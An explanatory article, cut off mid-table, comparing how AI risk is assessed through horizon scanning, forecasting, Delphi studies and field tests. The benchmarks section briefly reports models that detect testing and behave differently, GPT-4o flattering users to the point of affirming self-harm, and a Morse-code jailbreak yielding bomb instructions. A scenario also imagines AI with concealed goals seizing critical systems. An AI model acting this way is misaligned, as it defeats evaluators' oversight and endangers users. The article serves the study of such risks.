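# Assessing the risks of general-purpose AI: horizon scanning, forecasting, Delphi studies and field tests compared

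## The task of assessing AI risk, and where the methods come from

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model can draft a letter, write software, explain a laboratory protocol or operate a computer for a user. Assessing the risk of such a model means working out what harm could come of it, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. AI companies rely on these assessments when they decide whether to release a model, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for the most capable ones.

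People who assess AI risk mostly cannot rely on counts of past accidents, as a car insurer can, because the technology is young and changes every few months. They therefore borrow methods from other fields. Four of these recur in the literature on AI: horizon scanning (a structured search for early signs of new issues), forecasting (putting probabilities on stated outcomes), Delphi studies (surveys of experts in several anonymous rounds) and field tests (trials of a system with real people or in a real setting).

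### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For example, an AI model that can write working attack code is a hazard, and a hospital losing its computers for a week is a harm. The risk depends on how likely somebody is to use the model to attack a hospital successfully, and on how badly that would harm patients.

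Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find the same definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international standards on product safety. They set beside it an older one by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 treated risk as a set of triplets, one for each scenario:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

Here *s* is a description of what can happen, *p* its likelihood and *x* its consequences. The triplet keeps these separate, whereas a single number would merge them. Suppose one scenario has a 1-in-10 chance each year of killing ten people, and another has a 1-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million. Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives one expected death a year for both. Few governments would treat the two alike, and much of the worry about AI concerns rare scenarios with very large consequences.

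Risk-management standards split an assessment into three steps. Risk identification finds and describes what could go wrong. Risk analysis estimates how likely an identified harm is and how severe it would be. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with a criterion, such as a maximum tolerable probability, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Setting the criterion means choosing how much risk to bear. Data cannot settle that choice, and for AI the developer often makes it. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before a model is released.

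### What older industries had to work with

The nuclear industry shows how the steps fit together when the data are good. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975 was the first to estimate the chance of reactor accidents systematically. Its analysts drew event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches at each safety system that may work or fail. A fault tree traces the failure of a system back to the failures of its parts. Engineers then attach a frequency to each branch, using operating records, component tests and expert judgement.

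If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation and the emergency cooling independently fails to start once in 100 attempts, both failures happen together about once in 100,000 years of operation. A full study covers thousands of such sequences. The approach spread after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. According to Touzet and colleagues, such cascades had been hard to predict with the older method of checking a plant against a few fixed scenarios.

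That arithmetic needs failure counts, designs that stay the same long enough for data on last decade's pumps to apply to this year's, and parts that fail in known ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) stresses the last condition, arguing that a system that fails in expected ways is often preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Aviation goes further and requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, and can give answers of very different quality to the same question.

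General-purpose AI falls short of all these conditions, though not equally. Failure counts exist for some common harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites an estimate that photorealistic AI videos depicting child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. But Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is, even for well-documented abuses such as fraud, and there are no failure counts for a catastrophe that has never happened.

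General-purpose AI has no stable designs, so a new model can make a months-old risk calculation obsolete. Engineers also cannot list a model's components and ask how each might fail, because developers fit billions of numerical parameters to data rather than designing the model part by part. One model gave out bomb-making instructions when users wrote their requests in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after the model's release.

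Some older fields also lacked good data, so it matters which ones AI risk assessment learns from. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) names four traits of AI risk and pairs each with a discipline that deals with it: rapid change (finance), human adversaries (cybersecurity), breadth (the management of all the risks a large enterprise faces) and harm to society at large (environmental protection). It leaves out nuclear power as a model because plant technology changes slowly. Touzet and colleagues, by contrast, draw heavily on nuclear practice.

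Both positions are partly right. Analysts can break an accident into steps even when a design changes quickly, but the frequencies that a nuclear engineer assigns to those steps depend on the design changing slowly. Some safety engineers refuse to rely on such frequencies at all. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which works to keep submarines watertight, does not accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them.

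### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and major legislation takes years. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that turn out to be useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Developers face this problem too. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. If the danger was never there, part of that effort was wasted.

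One of the two mistakes is harder to undo than the other. A legislature can repeal a needless rule, though rules tend to persist. No one can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once copies have spread. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) note in *The Singapore Consensus* that waiting can make mitigation impossible. This supports early assessment but not any particular precaution, and it explains the interest in methods that produce usable results before the harm occurs.

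### What benchmarks and red-teaming leave out

Most testing of AI models today uses benchmarks or red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Both methods show what a model can do, but only in test conditions. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same. Unlike benchmarks, red teams can adapt to the system they are testing, but failing to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

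Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. OpenAI's tests in April 2025 missed how far its GPT-4o model would flatter users, to the point of affirming self-harm. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence of the model's real dispositions, because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

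Even a perfect test of capability would leave most of the sum undone. Touzet and colleagues review a formula that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which the upright bar means "given that":

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

A capability test helps estimate the first factor. If the results raise that estimate from 0.5 to 1, the estimated probability of harm doubles. But suppose nobody knows how many people would attempt the attack, or how often they would fail for other reasons, so that the last two factors together could be anything from one in a hundred to one in a million. The probability of harm is then still uncertain by a factor of ten thousand. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as an input to a risk estimate, and they criticize published assessments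 for largely stopping at those scores.

### Koessler and Schuett's search through other industries

Other industries have long had to estimate the kinds of factors that are missing here. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed those industries' techniques to see which ones AI developers could adopt. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks; the companies include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.) They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100.

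They then discarded techniques that deal only with risks to a business, leave out rare but extreme events, or guard against slips in routine work, along with many of those built for hardware failures. They kept ten of the rest, favouring techniques that can handle interacting causes, combine different people's views and assess future risks.

| Step | Technique | What it does | Advice to AI companies |
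|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and examines each for risks | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Works back from a risk to its causes by asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks and expose gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draws how events influence one another | Recommended |
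| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collects and combines expert judgements, mostly forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Estimates how one event changes the chance of others | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Charts causes, consequences and the controls between them | Recommended |
| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways in which a system's controls could fail | Encouraged |
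| Evaluation | Checklists | Prompt staff to judge the risks of routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett wrote that risk managers in other fields would find their list of techniques obvious, and that it would not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They also left out techniques made specifically for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. They chose techniques by how well each seemed to suit the problem, because hardly any had a track record with AI. Some have little record of accuracy in any field. For example, Koessler and Schuett report little evidence that the futures people develop in scenario analysis come about.

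Some of the exclusions are open to dispute. Fault trees and event trees, the core of the nuclear method, were excluded because they reduce a tangle of technical, economic and political causes to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, was excluded because it gives too little weight to rare events. Two years later, Touzet and colleagues recommended all three for AI, together with methods that represent how one event depends on another. The disagreement is over whether a simplified calculation with stated uncertainty is better than a more detailed description without numbers. Koessler and Schuett preferred qualitative techniques but thought that companies should at least attempt the numbers.

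### Where the international reports place the methods

By 2026 the list of candidate methods had grown. Bengio and colleagues list seven example practices for identifying AI risks, including threat modelling, scenario planning and forecasting. A second table lists fourteen for analysing and evaluating risks, including the Delphi method, field-testing, benchmarks, red-teaming, audits and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Horizon scanning is in neither table, but Bengio and colleagues present both as illustrations, not complete lists.

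Forecasting can help identify risks as well as analyse them, because people who have to write down a precise question about the future often discover a risk in doing so. Its placement under identification still looks odd at first, since a forecast is a probability, and estimating probabilities belongs to analysis, where Koessler and Schuett had put expert forecasts. The example that Bengio and colleagues give, comparing the likelihood of different economic outcomes from advanced AI, also looks more like analysis.

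The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda that more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers discussed at a conference in April 2025. In it, Tegmark and colleagues put all four methods under one heading, the assessment and forecasting of AI's effects on society. Field tests have their own subdivision, while horizon scanning and the Delphi method belong to another, for techniques suited to risks that have not yet materialised. Forecasting spans the whole heading. It includes usage data, trends and predictions of AI progress, and is revised as field tests produce results. The methods therefore inform one another in this scheme, whereas the Safety Report's tables list them separately.

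Tegmark and colleagues also judged that such structured techniques, common in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control, were "not yet widely used" for AI. Casper and Mindermann repeated this judgement in the July 2026 edition. They described capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous and the study of AI's wider effects as greatly under-emphasised. Neither statement rests on a survey of company practice, so they are best read as the shared impression of people close to the work. That impression agrees with what Touzet and colleagues found in published assessments. In a sign of change, Bengio and colleagues drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2026 Safety Report.

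### Four methods and what each produces

Public health and biosecurity agencies have long used horizon scanning to look for new diseases, pests and technologies before they cause trouble. A scan produces a list of issues that deserve a closer look, often ranked by priority.

Forecasting produces a probability, or a range of values, for a stated outcome by a stated date. Its modern form, in which predictions are scored for accuracy, comes mainly from intelligence analysis, where agencies wanted to know whose predictions came true.

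The Delphi study began as a military technique at RAND, an American research institute. It produces a panel's judgement and the reasons for it, including any disagreements that remain after the last round.

Field tests follow the pattern of clinical drug trials, which start small and controlled and then widen to ordinary use. A field test measures an effect, such as how much more of a task people complete with an AI system than without it.

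## Horizon scanning: looking for risks that are not yet on the list

A horizon scan starts from weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a possible change, such as an odd laboratory result or a new habit among a few users. Most weak signals come to nothing, so the people running a scan gather many and pick out the few worth investigating.

Conservation scientists have run a global horizon scan every year since 2009. The idea came from their failure to anticipate the effects of biofuel policy. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar measures. As Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, conservationists had not discussed what this might do to the environment, and the harm became apparent only much later. Sutherland thought the field could have foreseen the problem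 if anyone had been looking for it.

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as covering both threats and opportunities over the medium and long term. In risk assessment, scanning is part of the identification step. It adds new scenarios to the list of what can happen, and other methods are used to estimate the likelihood and severity of each.

### From 72 submissions to 14 issues

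In 2025, SJ Beard of the University of Cambridge and Matthew Connelly of Columbia University led a scan of how AI might change universities. Beard, Roehrick and colleagues describe every step in *A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education*.

The organisers first limited the scope to higher education and decided to list issues likely to emerge within five years separately from later ones. They recruited 27 people from universities, companies and research institutes in the UK and the US, and sent them a briefing on how AI might develop.

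Twenty-one of the participants then submitted two to five short summaries of issues each, 72 in all. An issue qualified if it was not yet prominent in the sector's discussions but could affect the sector substantially. It also had to be neither too broad nor too narrow, so the organisers circulated one topic worded at five levels of detail and asked for submissions between the extremes. The broadest version was "Regulation of generative AI", which is already familiar and too general to guide a decision, and the narrowest was a new AI module in one university's writing course, which would matter little elsewhere.

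For the first scoring, the organisers removed the names from the submissions and gave each participant ten issues to study and rate for likelihood, timescale and novelty. Each issue was examined by two or three people who had not submitted it and were not necessarily specialists in it. The organisers used the ratings to separate issues that were on the horizon from those already well known.

Participants then discussed the issues in two online workshops. Ten people at the first looked for connections between issues. Sixteen at the second concentrated on the issues that were most speculative, caused the most disagreement, or might need to be merged, reworded or removed. Neither workshop tried to reach a consensus. Scores stayed anonymous throughout, a practice taken from the Delphi method to keep people from deferring to the group.

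Forty issues remained for the second scoring, in which participants privately rated the importance of each and said when it would matter most. After the first 11 responses, the organisers dropped the nine weakest issues to reduce the work for the remaining participants. The participant list shows that 17 people completed this last survey, so the final choice rests on fewer judgements than the figure of 27 suggests.

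People use rating scales differently, and a generous scorer would count for more in a simple average. Beard and colleagues therefore converted each score *x* into a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - m}{\sigma}$$

Here *m* is the average of that participant's own scores and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose one participant's scores have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and another's have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. An 85 from the first and a 70 from the second both become 1.5.

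The 14 issues with the highest combined z-scores made the short list. One is the growth of "shadow curricula", in which students learn from AI explanations that their teachers never see. Another is that AI learning companions could replace teachers as students' main source of intellectual guidance. The list also includes the disappearance of the physical campus and the need to teach students how to help reduce existential risks.

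Not all 14 look new. Two concern students losing skills because they hand their work to AI, and researchers were already publishing on that. This may be partly because the last survey asked about importance and timescale but not novelty.

The conservation scan is stricter about novelty. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues explain the current procedure in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. An issue normally drops out if more than 55% of the panel has already heard of it, although panellists can argue for keeping it. The organisers also send out the long list in three different orders, because people score less carefully as they tire.

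| Stage | AI in higher education | Conservation, for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 27 people | 26 people, who consulted about 700 others |
| Long list | 72 issues | 96 issues, cut to 88 before scoring |
| First scoring | Ten issues per person, for likelihood, timescale and novelty | All 88 issues, from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and impact together |
| Discussion | Two online workshops | One workshop on 35 issues |
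| Second scoring | Importance and timescale, combined as z-scores | 1 to 1,000 again, combined as median ranks |
| Short list | 14 issues | 15 issues |

Sutherland and Ockendon put the whole annual budget of the conservation scan at £9,000. At that price, an AI company or regulator could afford to run a scan several times a year, which would suit a technology that changes too fast for an annual scan to keep up with.

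### A catalogue of known risks and a set of possible futures

Checking whether a risk is new requires a list of known risks. The fullest list for AI is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The AI Risk Repository* and have updated since. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks for classifying AI risks.

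Slattery and colleagues' search returned 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of them, using software that predicts when further reading is unlikely to find anything relevant, and identified 43 documents that qualified. Expert recommendations added another 31.

They then sorted the risks in two ways. A causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. A domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 narrower groups, such as fraud, unequal performance across groups of people, and overreliance on AI.

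The 1,725 entries are not all separate risks. Frameworks often describe the same risk in different words, which was one reason for building the database. The number of frameworks that mention a risk reflects how much attention it gets and is weak evidence of how likely it is.

Rarely mentioned risks are useful leads for a scan. Only 3% of the frameworks cover the welfare of AI systems themselves, and 7% cover risks from many AI systems interacting. An assessor who relies on a single framework will miss many risks, since even the most thorough one in the database's first edition left out about 30% of those found across all the frameworks, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). But a risk enters the database only after somebody has included it in a framework, so the database always lags behind emerging risks.

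Scenarios describe whole futures instead of single risks. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science wrote a set of scenarios for AI in 2030, which it published in April 2025. By then AI had moved from chatbots towards agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the office published an update in June 2026. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office made both sets.

For the first set, the office and more than 70 experts chose five questions that were both important and very uncertain: how capable AI would become, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would adopt it, and how countries would deal with one another. They gave each question two extreme answers for 2030, which produced 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every answer against every other and discarded inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five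 they found most varied and informative, and the team wrote each as a narrative.

The update treats job losses as a sixth question and rates each scenario on a five-point scale for all six. AI progress slows in two of the new scenarios and continues in two others. In the last, called Take-Off, progress accelerates sharply, and AI systems with concealed goals have gained significant control over critical systems.

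Officials use the scenarios to test policies. For example, they could test a hypothetical retraining scheme for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In the Slow Burn scenario, job losses stay confined to certain roles and sectors, so a small scheme would be enough. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of office workers by 2030, and the same scheme would be too small. The scenarios deliberately leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can add their own and see what changes.

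The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for the scenarios. Readers should not assume that each has a one-in-five chance, because the experts who voted for the first five chose them for variety and usefulness, and the real future may combine parts of several.

### Scanning what users write

The MIT taxonomy already includes emotional dependence on AI under overreliance, and in Slow Burn many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. Neither document can show whether such dependence is growing now. Finding out requires looking at what users are doing, and software can do much of the reading.

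Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts written on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. A program turned each post into a string of numbers representing its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each text with a few recurring features, then found the forum's common themes without anyone listing them in advance. A language model labelled the themes in plain words, and the researchers tracked each theme's share of posts over time.

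Most of the trends were unremarkable, such as a decline in questions about logging in as people got used to the product. Two themes began to rise almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025.

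Dai and colleagues tested whether anyone would have noticed at the time by replaying the posts in date order through a monitoring system they call PuLSE. It raises an alert when a chosen theme has become more than 5% more common than in earlier posts. The researchers set the statistical test so that the chance of any false alert is at most 10%, however long the monitoring runs.

The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, about six months before the public row of April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o extremely flattering. But OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o had already discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, and the Washington Post had published an article on AI therapy four days before the alert. Bloomberg published one that December. The alert would therefore have supplied a measured trend when press coverage was mostly anecdotal, but it would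 not have revealed an unknown risk.

Hindsight also helped, because Dai and colleagues chose the therapy theme by hand, already knowing what had happened. Themes learned only from the forum's first 16 weeks produced no alert, because they described later posts about therapy too poorly. The October alert depended on a version refitted in April 2024. A theme of gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone would have found it concerning. A live system would still need a person to decide which themes to watch.

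Later evidence suggests that the signal was real but does not show how much harm was involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Government Office for Science reports roughly 800 million weekly users for late 2025, so that would be about 1.2 million people. Research on the mental health effects is still thin, with small samples and no long-term studies.

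Forum posts are a poor measure of how common something is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post about what they find new or upsetting. An OpenAI study found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional engagement. Usage counts alone would not have shown how much the model mattered to some people.

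Software of this kind can only pick up what people choose to write about. It is unlikely to detect fraudsters' use of AI, since they do not usually post about it, and it cannot detect harms that have not begun, which a panel of experts can at least imagine.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A scan can fail by missing an issue that later proves serious or by flagging one that does not. Doctors judge diagnostic tests by two measures that also apply to scans. Sensitivity is the share of serious issues that the scan flags, and specificity is the share of harmless issues that it does not flag.

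Take an invented scan of 200 candidate issues, of which ten will turn out to be serious. The panel flags 45.

| | Became serious | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 152 | 155 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and specificity is 152 out of 190, or 80%. Those are respectable figures, yet only 7 of the 45 flagged issues, about 16%, prove real. Harmless issues are so numerous that even a modest error rate among them produces most of the list. If *b* is the share of all candidates that are real, then

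$$\text{share of flagged issues that prove real} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - b)}$$

With *b* at 5%, as here, 16% of the issues the panel flags are real. If 40 of the 200 issues were real, that share would rise to 47% with no change in the panel's skill. A list made up mostly of false alarms may therefore come from a competent panel working in a field where few worries come true.

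Figures from a real scan are similar. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, tested the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the health service about new medical technologies. They compared its predictions of which technologies would have a large impact with experts' opinions three to five years later. Sensitivity was 71% and specificity 73%. Only 14% of the technologies the centre had flagged proved important, but 98% of those it had passed over turned out not to matter much.

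The sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 92%. That is what five hits out of seven would give, so a couple more or fewer hits would have changed the result greatly. Simpson and colleagues still judged the accuracy acceptable. That seems fair for a service whose warnings mainly prompt further study, because a false alarm then only wastes some analysts' time.

The conservation scan looks better at first sight. Its organisers tracked the 15 issues they had flagged in 2009 through the scientific literature and the news. According to *Ten Years On*, five issues had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Changes in denitrifying bacteria, which convert nitrogen compounds in soil and water into gas, were among the four that had little effect or had not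 emerged. If moderate effects count as success, 11 of the 15 issues were hits, or 73%.

The conservation scan's 73% and the health scan's 14% are not comparable. The conservation organisers assessed their own scan, and an issue could score well by becoming widely discussed. They also checked only the issues they had flagged. Nobody listed the important conservation issues of the following decade that the 2009 panel had missed, so the scan's sensitivity is unknown. For AI risk, misses are more worrying than false alarms and harder to count.

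Some outcomes are hard to classify even in hindsight. Sutherland and colleagues' review of issues flagged for 2016 includes unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which an international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans for at least 16 years. The feared harm did not happen, but that does not make the warning a false alarm. Simpson and colleagues raise the same difficulty, since an early-warning service exists partly to change what happens next. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether a scan influenced how an issue later developed.

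The 2016 list also included artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sutherland and colleagues now point to its rapid development, but their evidence concerns AI tools that identify species and process images and sound recordings. The panel did well to flag AI so early. Still, the example shows how loose wording can lead reviewers to credit a panel for foreseeing something other than the issue it named.

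AI scans have no comparable record yet. The longer-term issues on the higher-education list are due to emerge only after 2030.

### What a panel knows, and why its scores are not probabilities

A scan can only draw on what its participants and the people they consult have come across. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote in 2019 that they had struggled to find panellists with a good grasp of the whole range of new technologies. For the 2026 scan, little more than a tenth of the roughly 700 people consulted came from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. The higher-education panel consisted of researchers, university leaders and people from companies in two countries. It had no category for students, although most of its 14 issues are about them.

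People who agree to spend days discussing AI tend to think that it matters. Beard and colleagues noticed that no participant disputed AI's great and growing importance for universities, even as devil's advocate. They call this an unavoidable selection bias, though organisers could reduce it by recruiting a few known sceptics.

Excluding well-known issues also distorts the results because what counts as well known depends on the panel. A panel of AI safety researchers would discard as too familiar many things that a hospital manager or a bank regulator has never considered. The rule also removes large problems that have already arrived. Sutherland and colleagues excluded six submissions about cuts and shifts in government funding, which were already happening and widely discussed. A scan for AI risks might likewise leave out AI-assisted fraud, so its short list is not a ranking of the biggest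 risks.

An issue's place on the list also doesn't show how likely it is. The conservation panel gives one score for novelty and impact together, so a near-certain change of moderate size and a remote catastrophe can get similar scores. Beard and colleagues asked about likelihood in their first survey, but only to help sort the issues. The z-scores behind their final list measure only relative importance, so an issue with a z-score of 1.5 might have a 5% or a 90% chance of happening. The team presented the 14 issues by timescale rather than by rank, partly to avoid "a false sense of forecasting precision".

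Most scan issues are also worded too loosely for forecasters to assign them a probability. Forecasters assessing the claim that AI companions will become students' main educational relationship would first have to decide which students count, how to measure a main relationship and what deadline to set. A usable version might be that, by the end of 2031, more than half of undergraduates in a named national survey will say they turn to an AI system before a teacher for help with their studies.

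## Forecasting: how probabilities are elicited, pooled and scored

Once the worry about AI companions is restated as a question with a named survey, a threshold and a deadline, a forecaster can assign it a probability. This provides the estimate of likelihood that a horizon scan leaves out, and anyone can later check the forecast against what happened.

Many published forecasts about AI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that began in June 2025. Its organisers introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

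### From a worry to a probability

Forecasting starts with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding how a question turned out. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, describes a case in which these rules decided the answer. LEAP's panellists had forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. Tight criteria settle arguments, but they can also exclude part of what people were worried about. Someone who cared about government intervention in general might well have counted the suspension.

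Forecasters then look for a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened or how fast a quantity has been growing. For example, the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI rose from 10.3 billion dollars in 2022 to nearly 21 billion in 2025. They will reach about 87 billion in 2031 if they keep growing by the same percentage each year, or about 42 billion if they keep growing by the same amount. LEAP's median expert forecast 46 billion for a world of slow AI progress and 70 billion for one of rapid progress, both between the two simple trends. An AI catastrophe has no past record, so forecasters have to borrow a base rate from pandemics, wars or earlier technologies, and that choice can matter more than anything they do afterwards.

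They then adjust for what is different this time. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment, and it is simplest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{event will happen})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{event will not happen})}$$

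A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If a piece of news is three times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. To go from 10% to 50%, forecasters would need evidence that is nine times as likely, rather than three. Few forecasters do this calculation for every news item, but it is a useful check on overreaction.

Forecasters also write down their reasons, which show what they disagree about. LEAP's panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. On the release question, those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. Recording their reasons also helps forecasters see which news should change their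 forecasts, and revise them when it comes.

### Scoring

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 30%, and it happens. Their scores are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.09. Both thought the event unlikely, so a single outcome says little about who has better judgement, and scorers average over many questions.

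Exaggerating does not pay. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting either 10% or 50% instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

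A good average score requires calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about a tenth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If a fifth of the events in a tournament happen, a forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated.

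The Brier score is not very sensitive to errors in forecasts of rare events. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%, the error adds (0.009)², or about 0.00008, to the expected penalty. Over a thousand such questions, that comes to only 0.08. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes such errors more. If the event occurs, a forecaster who gave 1% scores 4.6 and one who gave 0.1% scores 6.9. But telling the two forecasters apart still requires either a great many questions or the rare event to occur.

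Forecasters usually give percentiles for quantities. LEAP's experts saw a 25% chance that cybercrime losses would reach 93 billion dollars or more in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, so 93 billion is their 75th percentile. A suitable scoring rule penalizes each billion by which the outcome exceeds that figure three times as heavily as each billion by which it falls short. Forecasters then minimize their expected penalty by reporting the value they think has a 25% chance of being exceeded.

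### Pooling

A group's pooled forecast usually beats most of its members, because some of their errors cancel out. There are several ways to pool, and for small probabilities they can give quite different answers. The median is the middle forecast and the mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the *n* forecasters' odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

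$$O = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chances of several possible precursors of existential risk (Samotsvety, 2024). For an unintentional biological or chemical disaster, three forecasts were 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and for biological weapons they were 2%, 2% and 2.5%. The table shows pooled estimates for both sets and for two invented variations on the first.

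| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2.5% | 2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10%, 2%, 0.8% | 2% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 50%, 2%, 0.8% | 2% | 17.6% | 5.2% |
| 10%, 2%, 0.008% | 2% | 4.0% | 0.6% |

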